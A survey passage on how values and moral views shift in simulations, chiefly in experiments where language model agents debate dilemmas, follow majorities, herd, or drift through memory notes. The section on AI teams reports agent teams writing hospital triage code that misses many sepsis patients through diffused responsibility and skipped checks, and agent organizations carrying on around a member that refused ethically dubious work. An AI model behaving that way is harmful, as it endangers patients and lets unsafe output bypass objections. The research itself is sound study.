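De Wildt and van de Poel defend their model as a way to explore a theory and do not claim that it is accurate. Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, also classify its purpose as theoretical exploration. De Wildt and van de Poel argue that philosophical accounts of value change rest on a few examples and are hard to compare, and that turning an account into a program forces its supporters to say exactly what they assume. The supporters can then check whether those assumptions produce the phenomena that the account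 should explain. If they do, de Wildt and van de Poel think the account becomes more convincing. They also say that building the model taught them a lot, including that some modelling assumptions "are less innocent than they may seem".

The first part of this defence is sound. A working program shows that the theory is coherent enough to state as rules, and its runs show that the rules are sufficient to produce certain patterns. The runs can also correct mistakes about what the theory implies, as the result about lock-in did for two people who knew the theory well but had misjudged the consequences of their own assumptions.

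However, rules that produce a pattern in the model may not be what causes it in real societies. Moral argument theory, which its supporters have tested against decades of polls, also produces lasting changes in moral views, without new moral problems. De Wildt and van de Poel did not run a rival theory for comparison. They also concede that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the pragmatist theory or from something they added to make the program work. The model is available online, so other researchers could find out by removing the theory's assumptions one at a time. If moral revolutions still occurred when agents could recognise every problem without having the matching value, that part of the theory would not be needed to explain them.

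A model's success also counts for less if the model was unlikely to fail. De Wildt and van de Poel checked that the ranges of their settings were wide enough to generate the phenomena. They dropped moral progress and differences in values from their original list, because these would have required a different kind of model. They added the stability of values only after noticing that values could disappear from the simulation, "which seemed undesirable". These are reasonable steps in developing a model, but they make its success weak evidence for the theory.

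*COVID-19 and Changing Values*, by van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro, may offer better evidence. It tracked how often news articles in six countries addressed eleven values. In the first months of the pandemic, health and safety came up much more often, while democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality came up less. According to van de Poel and Kudina, the change later partly reversed. This pattern is consistent with value dynamism, but journalists would also write more about health during a pandemic if nobody's values had changed. A test would need separate measures of how severe a problem is and how much people care about the matching value. Under the theory, severity should rise before concern does, and concern should fade if the problem stays away long enough.

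## Language models that discuss moral dilemmas in small groups

In most of the simulations so far, a modeller wrote the rule by which agents change their views. Language model agents read what the other agents have written and reply without such a rule, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how the agents' stated views change.

Keshmirian and colleagues had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A model working alone read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision in it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The researchers prompted them to seek a consensus, to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it and to end each turn with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private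 reflection and gave a final rating.

Groups gave more utilitarian ratings than single models did. The coefficient for being in a group was 0.31 overall and 0.59 on personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms a person to help others, such as by pushing him. Ratings did not change significantly on impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

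These coefficients are changes in log odds, not points on the seven-point scale, so a coefficient of 0.31 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by e^0.31, or 1.36. If a model working alone gave a rating of 5 or more 30% of the time, a group would do so about 37% of the time with that coefficient and about 44% of the time with a coefficient of 0.59. The overall effect is slightly smaller than that for human groups in the Munich experiment. A more utilitarian rating can still be a disapproving one, since the models' average ratings of personal dilemmas when alone ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral 4.

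### Same shift, different reasons

According to the study that applied the CNI model to human groups, the groups became more utilitarian because they were more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that groups of language models become more utilitarian for different reasons. Depending on the model, the groups are less attached to norms or more impartial, meaning equally concerned for strangers and for people close to them.

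Part of the evidence comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures impartiality separately from willingness to harm some people for the good of others. The table's second column gives each model's shift on the dilemmas as a change in odds. The last two columns give the effect of being in a group on questionnaire responses, in log odds, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

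| Model | Odds of a more approving rating | Impartiality | Willingness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | × 5.2 | −0.3 | +3.4* |
| Qwen3 | × 3.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | × 2.2 | −5.4* | +1.6* |
| QwQ | × 2.0 | −0.8* | +2.6* |
| Qwen2.5 | × 2.0 | −0.2 | +1.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | × 1.8 (threes only) | −1.2* | +1.7* |

These figures are hard to reconcile with greater impartiality. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartiality rose when they pooled the models, but no single model shows a significant rise and three show a significant fall. The signs may be reversed, as they seem to be for some other coefficients in the paper. But then five of the six models would have become less willing to harm one person to benefit others, which would be odd if they had become more utilitarian. If the signs are correct, most groups seem to have become more tolerant of harm without becoming more impartial.

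The results on the CNI dilemmas are also inconclusive. With all the models pooled, groups differed significantly from single models on only one of the four versions, the one in which acting both respects the norm and does the most good. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in humans. But a rise in C should have its largest effects where consequences and norms conflict. In the earlier worked example, it changed responses to the classic dilemma three times as much as responses to this version. The difference between groups and single models was also barely significant (p = 0.045).

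The individual models differ more clearly. GPT-4.1 became more utilitarian only where the best outcome required breaking a norm. Llama 3.3 also shifted strongly on those dilemmas, but its groups became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes, which is contrary to utilitarianism. On a separate set of dilemmas about harmful omissions, such as hiding a partner's betrayal from a friend, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less approving, while groups of Qwen2.5 became more approving.

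An automated classifier labelled 39% of the arguments that models wrote alone as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 19% of those from groups. This difference superficially fits the stress explanation for human groups, but calmer wording isn't evidence that anything in the model was calmer. The features of an argument that are associated with utilitarian judgements in people also mostly didn't explain the models' ratings.

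A group of copies of a language model may shift in the same direction as a human group and still be a poor substitute for it. Someone who tested only the classic dilemmas would find a good match, but could then be badly wrong about how people would judge a case in which norms and consequences combine differently.

### Copies talking to copies

In one published example of these discussions, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands over one of them. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2 and the second at 3. They praise each other's points about coercion and limiting harm, and they raise their ratings to 4, then 5, then 6. They add almost nothing new in the later rounds. One agent goes up to 7 in its private reflection.

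Each agent treats the other's slightly higher rating as a reason to go higher still. Averaging cannot produce this increase, because two agents who start at 2 and 3 would end up between those ratings.

Nor would the climb be expected if the copies were only counting each other's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The agent picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and adds 1 to the weight of every answer it hears. Suppose that two copies both start with a weight of 3 on "acceptable" and 7 on "unacceptable", so each says "acceptable" 30% of the time. After hearing the other copy once, an agent's probability of saying "acceptable" becomes 4/11 if the other said "acceptable" and 3/11 if it didn't. On average, it is

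0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3

Any one conversation may move the copies up or down, but over many conversations the average stays the same. Choi and colleagues prove this for identical agents in general. They studied whether debate helps models find correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to moral answers. A shift in one direction across six models must therefore have another cause.

The content of the arguments may explain why the models' views change. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory that treats debate as inference about underlying concepts, which means debate can do better than a vote. Arguments for harming one person to save others may also be easier to elaborate over six rounds than a flat refusal.

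Longer deliberation, rather than social influence, could explain some or all of the shift. A model working alone wrote one argument, while each agent in a group wrote six and then a reflection. Keshmirian and colleagues did not include a single model that reconsidered the dilemma six times. An effect of deliberation would be consistent with the results from the students in Japan, who changed their answers more while thinking alone than during the discussion that followed.

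Two later studies of questions with right answers did include such a control. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), 29% of the agents that kept their answer when asked to reconsider alone switched to another agent's answer when shown only that answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that groups of three that began split two to one became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often when they talked as when the same agents reconsidered separately. Hearing from others therefore has an effect beyond that of reconsidering alone, but nobody has shown this for the utilitarian shift.

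The wording of the prompt could also matter, since the group prompt invited agents to adjust their opinions and the solo prompt did not. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o looked less utilitarian than other models on the trolley problem mainly because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested mostly gave utilitarian answers.

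This may not count as discussion. The copies have the same training and the same information, and the system prompt gave each of them only a name. The woman at dinner could learn from friends who had read or lived through things she hadn't, but a copy receives only text it might have written itself, so its agreement is not independent evidence that a view is right. Still, the exchange has the form of social influence, because chance differences in wording gave the two agents different starting points, and each revised its rating after receiving the other's reasons. It is perhaps best described as one model producing both sides of the exchange, with an instruction to agree.

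This is a serious defect in a simulation of human discussion. It matters less to someone who plans to run several copies of one model as a team, because those copies are what they need to test. Researchers can also make copies differ by assigning them personas. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas affected both the agents' first moral judgements and the outcomes of their debates, with political ideology and personality among the strongest influences.

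### Different models, different turn orders

The more direct remedy is to put different models in one group. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts on who was to blame and had up to four rounds to agree.

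When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. If Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 spoke first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an updating rule to these debates. Each verdict v gets a score, and the higher its score, the more likely the model is to choose it:

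score of v = the model's general leaning towards v + the dilemma's pull towards v + α (if v was the model's own last verdict) + γ × (number of agents who have already chosen v in this round)

Another term counts verdicts from earlier rounds. The number α measures inertia, and γ measures conformity within a round. The table shows both as odds.

| Model | Its own last verdict multiplies the odds by | Each matching verdict this round multiplies them by |
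|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two verdicts and another agent has just chosen one of them, it chooses the same one 90% of the time. Claude does so about 51% of the time. The rule also explains why GPT-4.1 seemed both stubborn and compliant. A model that speaks second in the first round has no earlier verdict to stick to, so only its tendency to conform applies. Agents here stick to their latest view, whereas under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule they stick to their first.

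The rule has no term for reasons, but the debates contained some sign that reasons played a part. When models that had disagreed reached consensus, the values they appealed to became 30% to 60% more similar, compared with 6% to 17% when they failed to agree. The models may have persuaded each other, or they may have changed their verdicts first and then adopted the reasons that went with them.

### Do newer models still shift?

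No later experiment measured whether groups of newer models become more utilitarian, so nobody knows whether that shift persists. The later experiments did measure how easily newer models change their answers, but the results conflict.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max on 78 moral dilemmas. In its group experiment, a model gave its judgement, read arguments from three copies of itself that had been assigned positions, and judged again. The two weakest models lost confidence almost in proportion to the number of copies that disagreed with them, much as simple averaging would predict. The five stronger models stayed confident when two copies disagreed and one agreed, and three of the five were most confident in that condition. When all three copies disagreed, the stronger models gave up their first answer in 41.5% of trials and the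 weaker ones in 91.5%.

Models were also influenced less by views further from their own. In a separate experiment with a single opposing argument, they moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position up to two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one four or more points away. This is a softer version of bounded confidence, because influence weakens with distance instead of stopping at a fixed limit.

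Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much less stability when they paired models from different companies and had them argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and safety questions (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*). Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. By contrast, Qian (2026) found that members of committees that included GPT-5.6 models ended with their initial answer in over 90% of comparisons (*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*).

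The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Geng and colleagues chose topics on which the models tended to disagree and told each to convince the other, while Qian used survey questions on political and social issues. Qian's experiment also suggests that expressed agreement can mean little. Depending on the committee, members strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies when told to use a friendly tone and in 10% to 19% when told to use a hostile one, but their answers rarely changed. The same politeness may partly explain the rising ratings in Keshmirian and colleagues' groups, which were told to seek consensus.

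### Teams that act worse than their members

Groups of models can also behave differently from single models without discussing any moral question. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

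Programs written by teams missed more cases than programs written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. Capability did not predict the gap in general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation.

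Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the analysis controlled for those behaviours. Another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between the behaviours and the gap look stronger than it was. The link was weaker on the news task.

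Srinivasan and colleagues never asked the agents for their moral views, but the remedies suggest that those views mostly did not change. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Making one of them responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, worked much better, and worked best alongside a written safety specification. If the agents had come to care less about patients, a new division of labour should not have helped so much. More likely, each agent kept its values but saw its job more narrowly. A direct test would be to ask every agent in private, before and after the work, how many missed patients a given saving could justify.

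An earlier study shows another way a team's output can change while its members' views stay the same. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write business proposals, some for ethically dubious requests. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so the final proposal reflected only the views of the willing agents. Someone who fitted an updating rule to such a team's proposals would find a moral shift, even though the objecting agent had never changed its mind.

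## Language models that follow the majority

When copies of a model discuss a dilemma, each one sees the others' reasons and how many of them disagree with it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of how many disagree. Its agents gave no reasons and saw only which of two positions every other agent supported. Populations of these agents could settle and stay on the position that the model itself leaned against.

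### Fifty agents and a list of positions

In a typical run, the program creates 50 agents, all copies of one model, and gives each a starting position such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, it picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents with their positions, and asks it to choose which position to support. The answer becomes the agent's new position. Agents have no memory and aren't told their own last position. Their names are random strings that change at every step, so no agent can build a reputation.

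De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions. Most pairs were political, such as open or closed borders, and six were trivial, such as cats or dogs.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided, they consistently ended up agreeing on self-identification. When 90% of them started out favoring biological sex classification, nearly every run ended with agreement on that position. When 70% to 80% did, runs with the same starting split could end in agreement on either position.

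This did not happen with every pair or every model. Gemma's agents always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels. Agents running on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved towards gender self-identification from every starting point.

### A rule with two numbers

De Marzo and colleagues describe a population by its balance of opinion, m, which is the share of agents supporting the first position minus the share supporting the second. If 70% support the first and 30% the second, m is 0.4. The chance that an agent picks the first position is then

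P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The formula equals 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h))), which is the same curve as in Maier and colleagues' learning model.

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose a language model has no leaning and 60% of the agents support the first position. With β = 1, an agent picks that position about 60% of the time, as it would in the voter model. This rises to 69% with β = 2 and 88% with β = 5. An infinite β gives the majority model.

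The number h is the model's own leaning, measured on the same scale as m. A leaning of 0.1 towards a position has the same effect on an agent as an extra 10-point lead for that position. With β = 2 and an evenly divided population, an agent with this leaning picks that position 60% of the time, and an agent with a leaning of 0.3 picks it 77% of the time.

The formula fitted almost all combinations of model and pair well. Physicists already used it to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use the existing theory of when a magnet stays pointed against that field.

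### When a population gets stuck

A position gains support, on average, when the chance that the next agent picks it is higher than the share of agents who already support it. Suppose β is 2 and 10% of agents support the position the model leans towards, so m is −0.8. If the leaning is 0.1, the next agent picks that position 5.7% of the time, which is less than 10%, so its support tends to shrink. If the leaning is 0.3, the chance is 11.9%, so its support tends to grow.

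In terms of m, the favoured position gains support whenever tanh(β(m + h)) is greater than m. A population can get stuck if this fails somewhere on the unfavoured side, where m is negative. Raising h lifts the curve tanh(β(m + h)) at every m, until it only just touches the straight line m from above. That point gives the limit, h_c, and the calculation takes three steps:

1. Where the curve touches the line, the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β.
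2. The touching point is on the unfavoured side, so m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β).
3. The curve and the line also have the same height there, so −s = tanh(β(h_c − s)). Undoing the tanh with its inverse, artanh, gives h_c = s − artanh(s)/β.

For β = 2, s is 0.707 and artanh(s) is 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. The majority can therefore override a leaning of 0.1 but not one of 0.3. If β is 1 or less, no population gets stuck, because the majority's pull is too weak to sustain itself.

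The table gives the limit for several values of β. The last column converts each limit into the chance that an agent with exactly that leaning picks its favourite when the others are evenly divided.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Largest leaning that the majority can override (h_c) | Chance of picking the favourite in an evenly divided population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
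| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

A test on an evenly divided population can therefore be very misleading. With β = 4, a model could pick one side almost every time in such a test and still get stuck on the other side if a large enough majority started there.

The initial support that the favoured position needs also depends on the strength of the leaning. With β = 2 and a leaning of 0.1, the favoured position loses if fewer than about 40% of agents support it at the start, and the population settles with about 48 of its 50 agents on the other side. The population could still shift to the favoured position by chance, but about 18 agents would have to switch against the majority before the leaning outweighed the majority's influence. De Marzo and colleagues call such states metastable, meaning very long-lived but not strictly permanent.

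The researchers tested the theory on 20 random pairs for each model, in runs that began with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs on which populations stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

### How many pairs are at risk

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a population can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The latter two are small, cheap models, and Gemini ran with its reasoning turned off and GPT-5 mini with its reasoning at the minimum, so their figures may not apply to the companies' best models.

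The percentages also depend on which pairs De Marzo and colleagues chose. Their list has three pairs about guns, three about abortion and two nearly identical ones about the right to die, so some topics count several times. They also tried five wordings of the prompt. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be at risk under one wording and safe under another.

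They call the stuck states "misaligned", which is a loaded word for what they measured. A population counts as misaligned if it settles on a position that goes against the model's own leaning, whether or not that leaning is good. If a model leaned towards a cruel position and the majority held it to a kind one, the population would still count as misaligned.

### How a population gets there

In the runs that ended against the leaning, De Marzo and colleagues had set the lopsided start themselves. In a further experiment, they started the population on the favoured side, added committed agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. The population returned to its old position when the leaning was strong, but kept the new one when the leaning was weak enough for it to get stuck. No agent remembered the committed agents, but every agent could still see a list of positions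 that they had helped to shape. In the main illustration, committed agents made up about two-fifths of all agents present.

A majority can also form without researchers planting one. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents running on 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs based on their titles and lyrics. Agents acted one after another, and in some populations they could see how many recommendations each song already had, starting from zero. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for every model.

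In the experiment from the 2000s that Hashemi and colleagues copied, early luck had lasting effects on people too. But in 15 of the 16 human populations, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time, while among the models it showed no consistent trend. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to real songs and chose which to download.

Groups can even reverse their agents' initial leaning without an early majority. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met in pairs, earned points for naming the same word and remembered their last five meetings. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" at first, yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This is possible because the model can favour a different word from its first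 choice after a history of successes and failures. The formula P(m) cannot represent this reversal because it assumes a single fixed leaning.

### Conformity as coordination

Following the majority is useful when agents only need to agree, as with which side of the road to drive on. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents two equally good options in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, later published in *Science Advances*. The same formula, with h = 0, fitted nearly every model. In theory, a population of N agents agrees quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

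In those experiments, β fell as groups grew, so most models could agree only up to a certain group size. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with about 200 for informal human groups. In the later experiments, which used different models and meaningful labels, β instead held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while h tended to shrink. This would make large populations easier to trap than small ones.

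In both sets of experiments, more capable models generally followed the majority more closely. De Marzo and colleagues therefore expect the problem to get worse as models improve. Their own comparison of larger and smaller versions of the same models supports this only weakly, since the difference was pronounced in just one of three model families.

In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more capable models herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 between capability and herding when songs were in order of popularity. Models that reasoned before answering also herded less than those that didn't. These results could be compatible with the earlier evidence. A weak model may follow the majority poorly because it reads a long list badly. Once a model can read the list, further ability may mainly give it better grounds for its own answer.

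### Questions with right answers

With factual questions, researchers can check whether the majority was right. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 models questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that four other models had all given the same answer, which was wrong. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one.

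| What the four wrong peers gave | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| An answer with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| An answer with a statement of certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Models conformed most where they were least able to check an answer. Across 57 MMLU subjects, conformity was lower in those the models knew better, with a correlation of −0.92. A model's size made no difference. If models conform because they can't check an answer, they may be especially likely to conform on moral questions, since they can't look up or calculate whether euthanasia is wrong.

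The rates vary a lot between experiments. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers only 13.3% of the time, and half as often when they reasoned step by step. Conformity rose to 17.4% when the prompt described both the model and its peers as AI assistants, and fell to 4.2% when it put the peers in a different group with a meaningless colour name. De Marzo and colleagues' prompts described everyone on the list as an AI, which may have made the models more likely to follow the majority.

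### Resisting wrong peers and hearing right ones

Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways to make models stand firm against their peers and measured two things for each. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is how often it gives up a wrong answer when they are right. The five methods that had the model answer immediately all improved one measure and worsened the other. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. An instruction to decide on the merits, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid this trade-off, still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

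*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why the trade-off is hard to escape. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. To block only harmful changes, a model would have to detect when its first answer was right, and then it would hardly need the filter. Hu measured how well signals could detect this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best available signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, but a filter would have needed about 0.96 to keep groups from settling on a shared error.

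Hu's groups also behaved much like De Marzo and colleagues' populations. Groups that began mostly right usually ended right, while groups that began mostly wrong usually became unanimously wrong. Adding agents or mixing different models did not help. However, the groups that began mostly wrong also had the hardest questions, so they differed from the others in more than their starting answers.

Step-by-step reasoning, the sixth method, was a partial exception to the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. Some moral questions resemble those in the first group, such as how a principle someone already accepts applies to a new case. Reasoning is less useful when people disagree about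 the principle itself.

The trade-off is also harder to judge for moral views, because there is no agreed list of right answers. An agent built to resist its peers, in the place of the woman at dinner, would have stayed just as sure of its original view. That would be a good result only if her friends were mistaken, and the agent's designer may not know whether they were.

### Two labels and no memory

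De Marzo and colleagues' agents choose a label, which is a minimal form of moral view. An agent that picks "meat consumption immoral" has not judged any act or considered any suffering. The prompt asks which opinion the agent wants to support, not which is right. It lists only other agents' positions, so a model could reasonably interpret the task as joining a group. Many of the pairs of opinions, such as large or small government, are political choices that people can disagree about without accusing each other of doing wrong.

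Two labels also can't represent any position in between. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models, to fill gaps in sentences. After reading that ten others had picked the same word, models chose it 49 percentage points more often if it was already among their own usual answers. If they had never used the word, the increase was 30 points when it was close in meaning to their favourite and zero when it was far from it. De Marzo and colleagues' formula also makes a model with a strong leaning less likely to follow the majority. But on a graded question, a population might move a long way in small steps, each towards a position close to its last.

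Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents their own previous yes/no answer as well as the percentage of peers who disagreed. The response was still S-shaped, but the tipping point varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed when only a minority did. An agent that sticks to its last answer is harder to draw into a bad majority and harder to draw out of one, so memory might make stuck states rarer but longer-lasting.

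### Would reasons weaken the pull?

Better arguments for one side could free a stuck population. In moral argument theory, a view with even a small argument advantage eventually wins, because agents hear one other agent at a time and the chance of hearing a view equals its share of the population. De Marzo and colleagues' agents see everyone at once and exaggerate the majority's lead when β is above 1, so a view with a small argument advantage can lose permanently.

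But reasons could also strengthen the majority. In a stuck population of 50, an agent might read 48 arguments for one side and two for the other. Since all the agents are copies of one model, the 48 would probably repeat a few points in different words. If the model weighs each distinct point once, it will consider the minority's arguments fairly, but if it counts every repetition as further evidence, the arguments will add to the influence of the majority's size.

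The experiments so far give the optimist little support. In Hussain and Nielbo's table, adding a one-line reason made wrong peers slightly more persuasive on two tests and made no real difference on the third. When Flint and colleagues let their agents add brief justifications, groups still developed preferences that individuals lacked, and these preferences still grew stronger with group size. In Dhayalkar (2026), *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, small models read peers' opinions on a factual claim one at a time, and the wording of the messages affected the views that simulated populations ended up with. Four of the eight models produced populations that became confident in false claims.

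Longer arguments have more varied effects. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents write statements about subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. The prompt assigned each agent a stance for or against the subsidies, and agents could see their own recent opinions. Without discussion, every agent on the five models tested stayed on its side. With discussion, agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still formed two separate camps, but only 60% of agents on Claude Opus 5 ended on the side where they had started. An agent that gave up its assigned stance may have been returning to the model's own leaning. In that case, discussion would have weakened the prompt's influence more than it weakened the model's view.

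None of these experiments separates the effect of the arguments' content from the effect of how many agents make them. A better test would start with a stuck population and show each agent every distinct argument once, without revealing how many agents support either side. If the population returned to the model's leaning, the researchers could then reveal the numbers and see whether it got stuck again.

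## Language model agents whose values may shift with accumulated experience

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' populations keep no memory of their past choices, but many deployed agents write notes and reread them later. The underlying model usually stays the same while the agent works, so experience can be stored only in these notes and in the text of the current session.

Suppose a language model agent plans the menus for a hospital canteen, and after two months it stops ordering pork. This could happen for any of three reasons, and the orders would look the same in each case. The agent may now give more weight to the suffering of pigs, which would be a changed value. It may have spent the past hour writing to an animal welfare group and still be answering in that group's manner, which would be a changed role or context and should pass once the session ends. Or its notes may have originally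 said that patients on one ward don't eat pork, and then been shortened several times until they said only "no pork". That would be a memory error, and the agent would still care about the same things as before.

### Agents built from a survey

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based 1,238 agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, work and politics in dozens of countries. Each agent received a respondent's age, country, occupation, religion and other details. The researchers used ten of the respondent's answers to place the agent at either end or in the middle of each of two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such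 as tolerance and having a say. The researchers also randomly varied how persuasive and how receptive each agent was.

The agents then talked in pairs, as members of an online group for people with similar occupations. Each conversation began with a claim about one of 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Before replying, an agent had to infer the other's values and consider whether it wanted to change them. After each conversation, the program added a record to the agent's memory. The record summarised the discussion, noted any change in the agent's stance and estimated the short-term and long-term effects on its two value positions. The agent read all its records before the next conversation. There were 3,895 conversations, about six per agent.

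Another language model judged which values the agents expressed. An agent counted as faithful if its first two conversations matched its assigned profile. Strict scoring required an agent assigned to one end of a scale to lean clearly that way, while lenient scoring also accepted a balanced position. Drift meant a difference between the values in an agent's first two conversations and those in its whole history.

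| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at the start (strict) | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Faithful at the start (lenient) | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted later (strict) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Ended traditional and survival-minded (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Ended balanced on both scales (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Under strict scoring, more than half of the agents running on each model failed to express their assigned values at the start. Few drifted after that, but the final populations had far too many agents with traditional, survival-oriented values and too few moderates.

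### Why low drift doesn't show that a simulation is faithful

Atif and colleagues measure drift relative to what an agent first said rather than its assigned profile. If an agent is assigned self-expression values but talks only about security in both its first and sixth conversations, its drift is zero. Every agent on a model that completely ignores its profile also has a drift of zero.

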